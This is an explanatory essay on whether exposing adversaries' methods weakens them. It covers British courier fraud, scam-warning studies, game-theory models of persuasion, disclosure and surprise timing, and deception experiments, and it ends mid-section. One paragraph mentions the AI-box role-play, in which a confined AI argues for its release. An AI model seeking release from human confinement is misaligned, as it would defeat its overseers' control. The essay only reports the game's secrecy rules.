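# Does publicising an adversary's past methods make those methods less effective later?

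## The question and the ways publication can change a method's effect

Publicising an adversary's method means openly describing how they persuade, deceive or break in. Police forces do this with telephone frauds, governments with the propaganda of rival states, and security researchers with flaws in software. They usually expect a method to work less well once people know about it. But the description may also reach people who want to use the method, and the adversary may see it and switch to another method. The same publication can have all of these effects, so the answer depends on how large each one is and on what "less effective" means.

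### A telephone fraud as an example

Courier fraud was common in Britain in the early 2010s; Londoners reported 2,556 offences in the year to March 2014. The caller claimed to be from the victim's bank or the police, said that something was wrong with the account, and invited the victim to hang up and ring the bank to confirm this. According to Out-Law News' *Telecoms companies cutting time to disconnect calls* (2014), some British networks kept a call connected for about two minutes after the recipient hung up. The fraudster stayed on the line and played a fake dialling tone, and an accomplice answered as the bank and asked for the account details. A courier then collected the card.

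The gang here is the *adversary*, the side that tries to persuade, deceive or break in against the other side's interest. The person who answers the phone is the *target*. A *defender* is anyone who can protect the target, whether that is the bank, the police, the telephone company, the regulator Ofcom or the target acting alone. The *method* is the repeatable routine with the open line and the courier, not any single call. A reporter who describes that routine in a newspaper *publicises* it. Householders, telephone engineers, the gang and people who have never tried fraud can all read the article.

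Each call is a *persuasion game*, in which a sender, who usually knows more than the receiver, tries to get the receiver to believe or do something. This gap in knowledge is called *information asymmetry*. It can concern the facts (the caller knows that no bank is calling) or the method (the caller knows that the line is still open). Someone who has read the article knows about the open line but still does not know whether a particular caller works for the bank.

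There is a small dispute of this kind about the AI-box game, a role-play in which one player, as a confined AI, argues for release and the other decides whether to grant it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first ran the game in 2002, wrote rules that keep the conversation secret unless both players agree otherwise, so that onlookers cannot read it and conclude that they would have resisted. Some people who follow the game reply that publishing transcripts would prepare later players to resist. Others think this effect is why a winning persuader wants secrecy.

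### Five effects of publication

Publicity may help targets recognise a method. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects complaints about businesses. Of those who had already heard of the scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the rest. News stories were the respondents' most common source of information about scams. The gap in losses is only a correlation, and the respondents had chosen both to report a scam and to answer the survey. Differences between scams may also explain part of the gap. Only 3% of those who reported a bogus tax demand lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported an online purchase scam, and people may have heard more about bogus tax demands.

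Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, cite more direct evidence from a 2014 study by Scheibe and colleagues. Past fraud victims who had been warned by telephone were better at resisting a telemarketing scheme two to four weeks later, especially if the warning had described that scheme. But the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, in *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), found that people forget warnings within weeks or months, that warnings tend to lag behind new scams, and that knowing about one scam may not protect them against another.

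Defenders may also repair the weakness. The open line was once a convenience that let people put down one handset and pick up the call in another room, as AOL's *BT tackles 'no hang up' fraudsters* (2015) recounts. TalkTalk cut the time a line stayed open to two seconds in September 2013, and Sky did the same in June 2014. BT had shortened it on about a third of its local exchanges by the time of the Out-Law News report and expected to need up to a year for the rest. By November 2015, most but not all major landline networks had finished. This kind of repair protects even people who never read about the fraud. It does not strictly require publicity, because the police can tell the telephone companies privately. Rules for publishing such research have to settle whom to tell first.

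An adversary may also adapt by changing its method after the old one becomes known. In 2014 a Metropolitan Police release carried by Professional Security listed new versions of courier fraud, in which the caller asks the victim to withdraw cash, supposedly to help a police investigation or expose a corrupt bank employee. Another telephone fraud persuades victims to move their money to a "safe account" that belongs to the fraudster. It cost Britons £23.6 million in 2014 and had become the country's most widespread phone scam, according to loveMONEY's *£23.6 million lost to phone scam cash transfer trick*. In all of these frauds the victim hands over money rather than a card. Fraudsters may have moved to them because of the warnings about cards and PINs, because of the shorter line delay, or because they paid better. The timing fits any of these explanations.

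City of London Police counted 1,891 reports of courier fraud across the UK in 2025, up from 1,721 the year before, with losses of more than £21 million. Offenders now use WhatsApp and courier services, and they send victims to jewellers to buy gold. But the fraud still starts with an unexpected call from someone posing as a police officer or bank employee, more than a decade after the police began to warn people about such calls.

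Copying is the use of a published method by people who did not know it before. An article detailed enough to help a householder spot the dialling-tone trick is probably detailed enough to explain it to a novice fraudster. How many novices take it up will depend on what else they need, such as equipment, accomplices and nerve. Fraud statistics are little help in measuring copying, because victims can't report where the caller learned the method.

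Lastly, people may grow more distrustful of everyone, including honest callers. The Metropolitan Police wanted some of this distrust, and one of its officers, Gary Miles, asked the public to question even calls that sounded genuine. But banks do sometimes need to reach their customers. *People receiving two scam calls each week on average, survey indicates* (The Independent, 2026) reported a survey for the building society Nationwide in which 28% of people were not confident of spotting a genuine call from their bank. In a survey of 1,000 consumers by MaxContact, a company with a commercial interest in answered calls, half had ignored a legitimate company's message because they took it for fraud (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK consumers screen calls amid contact centre trust gap*). Burke and colleagues raise a similar concern that fraud education might frighten people away from honest investments. It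 is hard to know how much of this distrust comes from warnings, because the average British adult gets two scam calls a week, and that alone would make most people wary.

### What "less effective" can mean

A person who asks whether a method has become less effective could have any of three quantities in mind. *Success per attempt* is the share of tries that work. The *number of attempts* is how often anybody tries. *Total harm* is what all the targets lose together:

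total harm = number of attempts × success per attempt × average loss per success

Suppose ten attackers make 100 attempts each, and 8% of the attempts succeed. That gives 80 successes. If publication halves the success rate and changes nothing else, the number falls to 40. If it also triples the number of attackers, the number rises to 120.

| | Attackers | Attempts | Success per attempt | Successes | Successes per attacker |
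| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before publication | 10 | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 8 |
| Success rate halves | 10 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 4 |
| Success rate halves, attackers triple | 30 | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 4 |

In the last row, every attacker succeeds half as often as before, but the public still suffers 40 more successful frauds. The break-even point is 20 attackers. In general, if publication multiplies the success rate by *r*, successes fall only if attempts grow by a factor of less than 1/*r*. The example assumes that newcomers are as skilled and as active as the original ten, which they may not be, and that each success costs the victim the same amount.

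British figures from 2014 show how much these quantities can diverge. The share of reported courier fraud calls that failed rose from 40% to 76% in a year, so the share that succeeded fell from 60% to 24%. Taken at face value, this means there would have had to be two and a half times as many attempts to produce the same number of successes. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who had received suspect calls rose from 41% to 58%, and losses to phone scams of all kinds rose from £7 million to £23.9 million, according to The Register's *Brits conned out of nearly £24m in phone scams in one year* (2014). The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because courier fraud is only one kind of phone scam. But someone who saw only the police figures on courier fraud would think the defenders were winning, which is the opposite of what the total losses suggest.

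The average loss can change too. A completed courier fraud in London cost the victim about £2,600 on average in 2013–14, while the national average per victim in 2025 was £15,311. Inflation and the switch from London to national figures explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. Police say purchases of jewellery and gold often bring in the largest sums.

American data show the same kind of divergence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received about 2.6 million fraud reports in both 2023 and 2024. Over that period, the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose by a quarter to $12.5 billion. In 2025, reports also rose, to roughly 3 million, and losses reached $15.9 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). The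 38% is not a success rate as the table uses the term, because most people who hang up on a fraudster never tell the FTC.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

We can't observe what would have happened without publication. Successful courier fraud calls fell in a year when telephone companies shortened the line delay and the police ran an awareness campaign. Officers credited both, and there is no comparison case that had the repair without the publicity. Earlier research on crime faced the same problem. Hijackings of American aircraft dropped dramatically after 1972, around the time that airports began to screen every passenger, but Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, still had to consider whether hijacking was a fad that would have died out anyway. Newspapers also tend to write about a fraud when it is at its height, so some decline afterwards is likely whatever they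 print.

Publicity can also change the measurements, because people who recognise a fraudulent call may be more inclined to report it after a campaign. If reports of successful calls stay at 60 while reports of failed calls rise from 40 to 190, the failure rate goes from 40% to 76%, the same change that the Metropolitan Police announced, even though just as many calls succeed. Reporting of failed calls would have to rise nearly fivefold to account for the whole change, which seems unlikely, but a smaller rise could account for part of it.

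The methods that come to light are not a random sample either. In the London Assembly's *Online Crime Evidence*, the Metropolitan Police said that fraud can go unreported because victims are embarrassed, because they expect nothing from the police, or because neither the victim nor the police realise that an offence has taken place. The best deceptions may therefore be missing from the record. The press, on the other hand, tends to cover methods that have already done a great deal of damage. A study of exposed methods could therefore mislead in either direction, because it might cover clumsy methods that were already failing or unusually strong ones that would survive almost any publicity.

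Very occasionally, researchers obtain an adversary's own records. For *Using Scammers' Data*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) obtained the records of four mail fraud businesses, covering nearly 20 years. They found that 62% of the victims had responded to more than one solicitation. Such records include people who never complained to anyone, but they cover only businesses whose records researchers could obtain.

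Researchers can also construct the missing comparison themselves. In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (2024), Joras Ferwerda and co-authors studied a mass message that a large Danish bank had sent to its clients over 40. They compared clients just above the age limit with clients just below it, before and after the message, and found no significant effect on fraud. In *Calling all fraud fighters!* (2026), Langton, DeLiema and colleagues worked with the US Postal Inspection Service on a randomised trial. According to an earlier summary, *A fraud awareness mail campaign*, the researchers took the addresses of older people who had already paid money to mail fraudsters and randomly assigned them to receive a warning letter, the letter plus five further mailings, or nothing. The warnings significantly reduced repeat victimisation. The two results can both be right, because a personal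 letter to somebody who has just lost money is very different from a mass message to bank clients.

Both studies measure little besides recognition. They compare people who received a warning with people who did not, while the same fraudsters targeted both groups. If the warnings had led the fraudsters to change their script, both groups would have met the new script and the comparison would have missed the change. It would also have missed the effect of a repair to the telephone network, or of a newcomer learning the trick from a leaflet. To detect those effects, a researcher would need separate populations with separate adversaries, which hardly any researcher has outside a laboratory. This is part of the appeal of formal models, where the theorist decides what each side knows.

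## What game theory says about known methods and surprise

Most of the models below assume what Kamenica (2019) calls a standard decision maker, who understands how the sender produces the information and draws the correct conclusion from it. Players in laboratory games often don't do this, so the models can't predict how much a warning will help. But they can show which methods fail against a fully informed target and which keep working.

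### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and each investigation ends in a report of "guilty" or "innocent".

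In a simpler version of the paper's story, there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The prosecutor reports "guilty" every time, and the judge, who doesn't know this, believes every report and convicts all 100. Then a newspaper reveals the prosecutor's habit. The reports are now worthless to the judge, because guilty and innocent defendants get the same one. With only the 30% chance of guilt to go on, she acquits everybody, so publication has made the method fail completely.

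In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version the judge knows the method from the start, and the law binds the prosecutor to it. He must report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fixed fraction *q* of the innocent ones. That makes 30 + 70*q* reports of "guilty", and 30 of them are true. The judge convicts on such a report if

30 / (30 + 70*q*) ≥ 1/2, which means *q* ≤ 3/7.

At *q* = 3/7 the prosecutor reports 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent. She also knows that the prosecutor chose the rule to get as many convictions as possible. She still convicts, because each report leaves her at exactly 50%. (She is then indifferent, and the model assumes that she does what the prosecutor prefers. A very slightly smaller *q* would give her a positive reason to convict.)

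| Prosecutor's method | What the judge does | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports everyone, in secret | Believes every report | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Reports everyone, and the judge knows | Ignores the reports | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Binding rule: report only the guilty | Believes every report | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Binding rule: report the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | Convicts on "guilty" | 60 | 30 | 70 |

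Publication therefore stops methods from working if they rely on the target's ignorance, but methods that an informed target has reason to go along with still work. The last column shows that under the 3/7 rule the judge gets 70 verdicts right, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without any investigation, but far better than the 30 she got right when she was naive. So a known method can go on persuading people while doing them much less harm than it did as a secret.

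The rule works because the judge convicts only if her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. A report of "innocent" does not hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway, while a report of "guilty" raises her belief from 30% to that threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in this way whenever there is some information he would want to share and a small change in the receiver's belief would not change what she does.

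The judge's threshold also limits how often the prosecutor can win. If she convicts at a probability of *t* or more, he can win at most 0.3/*t* of the cases (for any *t* above 0.3), which is 60% at a threshold of 50% but only 33% at 90%. Asking for better evidence thus protects an informed target even when the method stays the same. The prosecutor also has to know the threshold. If he designs his rule for 50% and the judge requires 55%, he gets no convictions. Robertson finds the same fragility when the judge is loss-averse, meaning that she weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. A prosecutor who underestimates her loss aversion can't persuade her.

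### Why the rule has to bind

Once the judge convicts on every report of "guilty", the prosecutor would like to report the other 40 innocent defendants as guilty too. If he can do this without her seeing, she has to expect it, and his reports become worthless again. Promising in a press release to stick to 3/7 would change nothing, because he would make the same promise if he meant to cheat.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of real senders who can commit. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies register the design of a trial before they recruit anyone. A school can adopt a coarse grading scale, so that employers know how the grades work but can't tell good students from very good ones. A sender can even withhold some results and do just as well, as long as he can't fake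 the ones he shows and the receiver knows which test he ran. The paper also proves that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does, so 60% is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can get from a rational and informed judge.

When the police describe a fraudster's script, the public learns what he has done, but no court binds him to use the same script again. Most exposed methods therefore belong in the second row of the table, where they fail.

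Some known deceptions can keep working, though, because honest people make the same kind of call. Suppose a customer will follow a caller's instructions if at least half of the calls that sound like this one really come from her bank. If the bank makes 30 such calls, fraudsters can make up to 30 of their own before she does better to hang up on everyone. This is true even though the fraudsters haven't committed to anything, because the genuine calls make the fake ones credible. If she insists on being 90% sure, the fraudsters can make only three. A newspaper article that shows her how to tell the two kinds of call apart would stop the genuine calls from making the fake ones credible, but an article that only tells her fake calls exist may not change what she does.

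A known bluff can also work between open enemies. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, study two sides who divide their resources among several battlefields. One side, which may be strong or weak, adopts a publicly known rule for signalling its strength. A strong side always signals strength, and a weak side sometimes does. The opponent sees the signal and decides how many resources to commit. Suppose that strength is 1.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, that the battlefields are worth 1 in total, and that each unit of resources costs the opponent 0.5. By their formula, a weak side should bluff 40% of the time. The opponent knows this and still stays out whenever it sees the signal for strength. For some values, the best rule almost doubles the signaller's payoff compared with no signal. As with the prosecutor, the result depends on the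 signaller choosing a rule in advance and being unable to abandon it secretly.

### Silence, and methods that stay hidden

Many persuaders say nothing false but leave things out. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed senders who must tell the truth but can withhold some of it. In their models, the audience infers that anything withheld is unfavourable to the sender.

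In a simple example, five used cars are worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Each seller has an inspection report that proves the car's value, and can choose whether to show it. If nobody shows a report, a buyer will pay the average, £3,000, so the owner of the best car can do better by showing the report. The other four cars are worth £2,500 on average, so the owner of the £4,000 car shows the report too. The average falls to £2,000, then to £1,500, and each time the owner of the best remaining car has a reason to show the report. In the end only the owner of the worst car stays silent, and buyers infer that the car is worth £1,000. Economists call this *unravelling*.

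The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the reports exist and asks why this seller has not produced one. A buyer who assumes a silent seller's car is average will pay £3,000 for a car worth £1,000. Telling such buyers about the trick should help them a great deal. It will help less if some sellers have no report to show, because a seller may then be silent for an innocent reason.

*On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) finds that a sender does at least as well with an open method as with a hidden one, though the examples of the prosecutor and the car sellers might suggest that senders prefer to hide their methods where they can. The paper compares *overt persuasion*, in which the sender announces how the signals will depend on the facts and is bound by the announcement, with *covert signalling*, in which the receiver sees only the signal and has to guess the rule behind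 it. The ratio of the sender's covert payoff to the overt payoff never exceeds 1.

One of their examples shows why. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants to be exactly right, while the sender wants the guess to be too high by a small amount *b*, say 0.05. The sender's loss is the square of the distance between the guess and the one he wanted. If he can publicly commit to a rule for what he will say, his best rule is to tell the exact truth. The guess is then 0.05 lower than he would like, and he loses 0.0025. If he can't commit, the receiver will expect him to inflate any precise figure, so only vague messages are believable. The most informative equilibrium has three messages: the number is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. His average loss rises to about 0.018, seven times as much.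 As *b* shrinks towards zero, covert signalling does worse and worse relative to open signalling.

Secrecy may still help a deceiver. In the covert game, the receiver does not see the rule but guesses it correctly, because equilibrium here requires it. Li and Zhu therefore compare a receiver who has read the rule with one who has worked it out, and neither resembles the naive judge who convicts all 100 defendants. The proofs also assume that equilibria of a suitable kind exist.

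The two payoffs are equal in a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The target can ignore any message and do as well as she would have without it, so the sender can't gain from sending one, whether or not the target knows the rule behind it. But a bank customer gets calls from honest callers as well as fraudsters, and would lose something by ignoring them all.

### Random choice and mixed audiences

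A side in a zero-sum contest can also protect its method by choosing at random. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allied landings of June 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked in Normandy. In slides from an earlier version (Crawford, 2001), the Allies gain nothing if the Germans defend the place the Allies attack. Attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 1 to the Allies, and attacking an undefended Calais is worth more because it is easier. One value he uses for Calais is 1.4.

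The Allies' best plan is to attack Calais with probability 5/12 and Normandy with probability 7/12. If the Germans defend Normandy, the Allies gain 1.4 × 5/12 = 7/12 on average. If the Germans defend Calais, the Allies also gain 1 × 7/12 = 7/12. The Allies' average gain is therefore the same even if the Germans know these probabilities, but if the Germans learn the actual destination, they can defend it and the Allies gain nothing.

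Suppose the Allies chose Normandy 80% of the time. A German staff that found this out would defend Normandy, and the Allies' average gain would drop to 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. Exposure can greatly reduce the average gain from a predictable habit like this, but not from a lottery with well-chosen odds.

In this standard analysis, nobody is fooled. The Allies may announce where they will land, but the announcement carries no information and the Germans ignore it. To explain why people lie anyway, Crawford drew both the sender (the Allies) and the receiver (the Germans) from mixed populations. Some receivers believe what they hear. Others, called inverters, assume the opposite. The rest are strategic and work out their best reply to the whole mixture of senders. The senders include simple truth-tellers and simple liars, who all attack Calais, and strategic senders, who choose both the lie and the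 landing site.

A strategic sender picks the announcement that fools the larger of the two simple groups. The table applies Crawford's formulas to four invented audiences, assuming that Calais is worth 1.4 and that few senders are strategic.

| Believers | Inverters | Strategic receivers | Sender announces | Sender attacks | Sender's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | Normandy | Calais | 1.12 |
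| 45% | 10% | 45% | Calais | Normandy | 0.90 |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | Calais | Normandy | 0.90 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | Calais | Calais | 1.12 |

Publicising the lie should reduce the number of believers. The sender's gain falls from 1.12 to 0.90 when the first 35% of the audience become strategic, but it doesn't fall further when another 25% do. Strategic Germans defend Calais even though they know about the feint, because most of the senders they might face really will attack Calais, and they lose more if it is undefended. They accept that the occasional clever sender will fool them. If clever senders were common, the strategic receivers in the third row would start to mix their defences, and the sender's gain would drop to 0.58 (7/12), as in the standard game.

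In the last row, most of the public has learned to assume the opposite of whatever it hears. The sender then tells the truth and does as well as he did against the believers. A warning that produces blanket distrust therefore gives the adversary a new habit to exploit, because such distrust is as predictable as blanket trust.

Seeing more of what the adversary is doing can also sometimes help the adversary. Crawford describes Hendricks and McAfee's earlier model of the same landings, in which the attacker splits his forces between two sites and the defender gets an imprecise view of the split. Improving a poor view hurts the attacker, but once the view is fairly good, improving it further helps him, because he then arranges his forces so that it reveals nothing.

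### Surprise as a resource that use can destroy

Adversaries often hold a secret method that still works and have to decide when to use it, since using it may reveal it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons all pose this problem. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the 1979 model to stockpiles of secret ways into other countries' computers.

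In each period, say a year, the adversary learns how much it would gain by using the method now. Call these the stakes, *x*. It doesn't know future stakes, only how likely each level is. The model needs four more quantities:

- *S* is the chance that the method still works next period if the adversary uses it now. Axelrod and Iliev call this *stealth*.
- *P* is the chance that it still works next period if the adversary waits. They call this *persistence*, and it is normally higher than *S*.
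- *w* is the discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 next period.
- *V* is the value of holding a working method at the start of a period, before the stakes are known.

An adversary that uses the method now gets *x*, plus a chance *S* of still holding something worth *V* next period, for a total of *x* + *wSV*. One that waits gets *wPV*. Using it is therefore best when

*x* + *wSV* ≥ *wPV*, that is, when *x* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

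The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the method. It equals the extra risk of losing the method, *P* − *S*, times what the method would have been worth next period.

*V* depends in turn on how the adversary plans to behave. Suppose that it uses the method whenever the stakes reach some threshold, that this happens in a fraction *F* of periods, and that the stakes average *G* when it does. Then

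*V* = *F*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *F*)*wPV*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *FG* / [1 − *wP* + *Fw*(*P* − *S*)].

In this example, a fair die sets the stakes, from 1 to 6, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.3. The table gives the method's value under each threshold, first for a method that will probably stay secret if the adversary doesn't use it (*P* = 0.9), then for one that defenders may well discover anyway (*P* = 0.5).

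| Use the method at stakes of | *V* if *P* = 0.9 | *V* if *P* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| 2 or more | 5.21 | 4.76 |
| 3 or more | **5.45** | 4.48 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | 3.91 |
| 5 or more | 4.95 | 3.01 |
| 6 only | 3.57 | 1.72 |

With *P* = 0.9, the adversary does best to wait until the stakes reach at least 3, and the method is worth about 5.45. This fits the inequality, since using the method gives up 0.9 × 0.6 × 5.45, or about 2.95, in future value. With *P* = 0.5, the method is worth about 4.79 and using it gives up only 0.86, so the adversary uses it at any stakes. A greater risk of exposure therefore lowers the method's value and leads the adversary to use it sooner.

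If the adversary's gain is the target's loss, *V* also measures total discounted harm, which falls by 12% when *P* drops from 0.9 to 0.5. But expected harm in the first period rises from 3.0 to 3.5, because the adversary no longer holds back on a roll of 1 or 2. Someone who measured harm only in the first period would wrongly conclude that the threat of exposure had backfired.

Defenders can also lower *S* by catching and publicising a method faster once the adversary has used it, which has the opposite effect on timing. If *P* stays at 0.9 and *S* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the value drops to 4.55 and the adversary now waits for a 4. In the model, the effect of publicity therefore depends on what defenders publish. A description of last year's operation mostly threatens methods that adversaries have already used, but research that uncovers a whole family of weaknesses also threatens methods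 still in reserve, which gives their owners a reason to use them sooner. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to the market in undiscovered software flaws, where more searching makes rediscovery more likely and so leads owners to use the flaws they hold sooner.

How much the stakes vary also matters. Telephone fraudsters, for example, earn roughly the same each week. If the stakes are always *x*, a method is worth *x*/(1 − *wS*) to an adversary that never waits. Substituting this into the inequality shows that waiting is never better, whatever *P* is, so only *S* matters for such adversaries. Cutting *S* from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the value of their method from 3.6*x* to 1.6*x*.

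States face a few events that matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With *w* = 0.9, *S* = 0.3 and *P* = 0.9, the adversary waits for a 16 or a 32. A fall in *P* to 0.5 then reduces the method's value by 31%, compared with 12% for an ordinary die. The threat of discovery therefore hurts an intelligence service that saves its methods for rare, important events more than a criminal who uses them often.

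Patient adversaries save their best methods, so their past methods are a poor guide to what they can do. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may become overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. The opponent's predictable behaviour while little was at stake may have been deliberate. A defender who publicises every method it has seen is therefore mostly exposing methods the adversary was willing to lose.

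Axelrod also thought the theory could help in writing treaties. If two sides withdraw their forces in stages of about equal importance, breaking the agreement by surprise is never worth much more than usual to either side.

### The historical cases and the model's assumptions

Axelrod and Iliev test the model on four cases. The first is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and the attack might have failed if anyone had found and fixed one, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers took great care over stealth, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's programme was worth most before the country could build a weapon. All three conditions favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

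The second is Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco soon afterwards, which reached 30,000 workstations. It had little stealth, and Aramco cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggest that the attackers were in a hurry. Axelrod and Iliev explain this by the high stakes, since Iran presumably felt it had to show that it would respond.

Chinese cyber espionage, the third case, is harder to explain. It continued for years at moderate stakes, even though targets often discovered it. The paper suggests that China may have expected its methods either to go stale soon or to go unnoticed by careless targets, many of whom had not installed available patches. The second explanation matters for publication because a known method can keep working against people who do nothing about it.

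The last case is economic. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship, and China stopped exporting rare earths, the minerals that electronics and car makers depend on. China controlled 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then began to invest in other sources. China's hold over the market would probably have lasted for years if it had not been used, and its use was obvious to everyone, so by the model China should have waited for a more important dispute. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had lost the ability to coerce others in this way again. That judgement was too strong, as China used rare-earth export controls as leverage again in 2025. Other countries had known about the method for 15 years but still had not built enough mines and refineries.

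These cases are weak tests of the model. Nobody measured the stakes, *S* or *P* beforehand, and Axelrod and Iliev partly infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. If an attacker moves early, one can always say the stakes must have been high. Only the rare-earths case goes against the model, and there they conclude that China made a mistake. A post on a University of Kent blog similarly complained that anyone using the model has to guess some probabilities and measure things that can't be measured. Axelrod and Iliev do offer some benchmarks. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers, which would put *P* close to 1 for a weapon built on one of those flaws. But Axelrod and Iliev agree that estimating the gains from an attack is the most pressing problem.

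The model also assumes that the stakes vary at random, unaffected by anything the adversary does. This seems reasonable for a spy who waits for a war to break out, but less so for a government that can start the crisis in which its secret method will be useful, or for one whose attack makes the next few years more dangerous. The model maximises the average gain, so it does not account for any dislike of risk.

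The target hardly acts in the model, which treats *S* and *P* as fixed numbers, although Axelrod and Iliev recognise that both depend on how vigilant the target is. They also leave for later the case in which each side holds secret methods against the other. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) had already asked whether mutual fear could lead two rational players to attack, with each one's fear of the other's fear raising the danger. If each side expects the other to strike early, neither can count on its own method still working later, so waiting loses its value for both.

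The model also assumes that an adversary can't replace a method that fails, but real adversaries develop new ones. If the adversary can replace a method at once with an equally good one for 1 unit of payoff, exposure takes away only that 1 unit, even if the method was worth 5.45. Such an adversary has little reason to save its method for a high-stakes occasion, so easily replaced methods should appear early and often, whatever defenders publish. Exposure should do the most damage to methods that took years to build, such as a well-placed double agent.

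A defender who knows an adversary's secret method often keeps secret how it found out. Publishing the method puts that source at risk, and the same inequality applies, with *V* now the value of the source. In the Second World War the British were reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, a secret known as Ultra. Axelrod notes a dispute about whether they let the bombing of Coventry in 1940 go ahead to protect it. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that they did, while the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn argued that nobody had deliberately sacrificed the city.

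## Laboratory persuasion games in which players see the other side's record

In most of the previous section's models, the target fully knows the sender's method. Real targets usually know much less, and often have only a record of what the sender has said before and whether it was true. Economists can control that record in a laboratory game and pay players for judging it well. Players in the experiments below aren't told how a deception works, so their choices show how much people work out for themselves from past rounds, and therefore how much a published explanation could add.

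### Trusting silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people infer the worst from silence, as the unravelling argument assumes. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing, but can't show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. As with the silent car sellers, receivers should in theory take silence to mean a 1, the lowest value.

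Senders showed their high numbers and withheld the low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing, and the beliefs they stated to the experimenters were also too generous. On average, senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately, and those who expected high guesses withheld more.

Suppose that receivers guess 2.2 whenever a sender is silent (an invented figure). Senders with a 1 or a 2 then gain by staying silent. The true average behind the silence is 1.5, so receivers overestimate by 0.7. If receivers learn the true number after each round, their guesses should drift down towards 1.5. A sender with a 2 then does better to show it, and silence starts to mean a 1. The excess trust that Jin and colleagues found was indeed a feature of play without repeated feedback.

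Such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. Diners at a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene rating seldom find out what the rating was. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure therefore urged policymakers to help customers understand what it means when a business doesn't disclose information.

### Four truths and a lie

Feedback is less useful when the sender plans around it. In the Second World War, the Germans took over the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate, important information over its radios, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a key moment. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) built a game around this tactic in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*.

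In each of 20 rounds, a computer picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees the number and sends a message about it, true or false. The receiver chooses any number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the computer's number, so the receiver does best by choosing an honest estimate. The receiver then learns whether the message was true. Round 5 counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth, and the rest are people who earn more the further the receiver's choice is from the computer's number. Receivers in the main version knew that human senders lie half the time on average, but not that these senders wanted them to be wrong.

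In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, about 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. The standard equilibrium, in which everyone reasons perfectly, predicts about 14%. If the tactic were common, perfect reasoners would stop trusting a clean record in round 5, so telling the truth early would gain the sender very little. Real receivers mostly did not become cautious in round 5, and the tactic earned senders more than the other observed strategies.

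Their explanation is that about three quarters of players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver takes "human senders lie half the time" to mean half the time in every round. A human would then have only a 1 in 16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row, so the receiver concludes that a sender who does so is probably a machine. The table follows a sender who has not yet lied, and compares this receiver's estimate of the chance of a lie with the true chance in the population that Ettinger and Jehiel use to fit their data. In that population, a quarter of the human senders use the tactic and the others lie at random.

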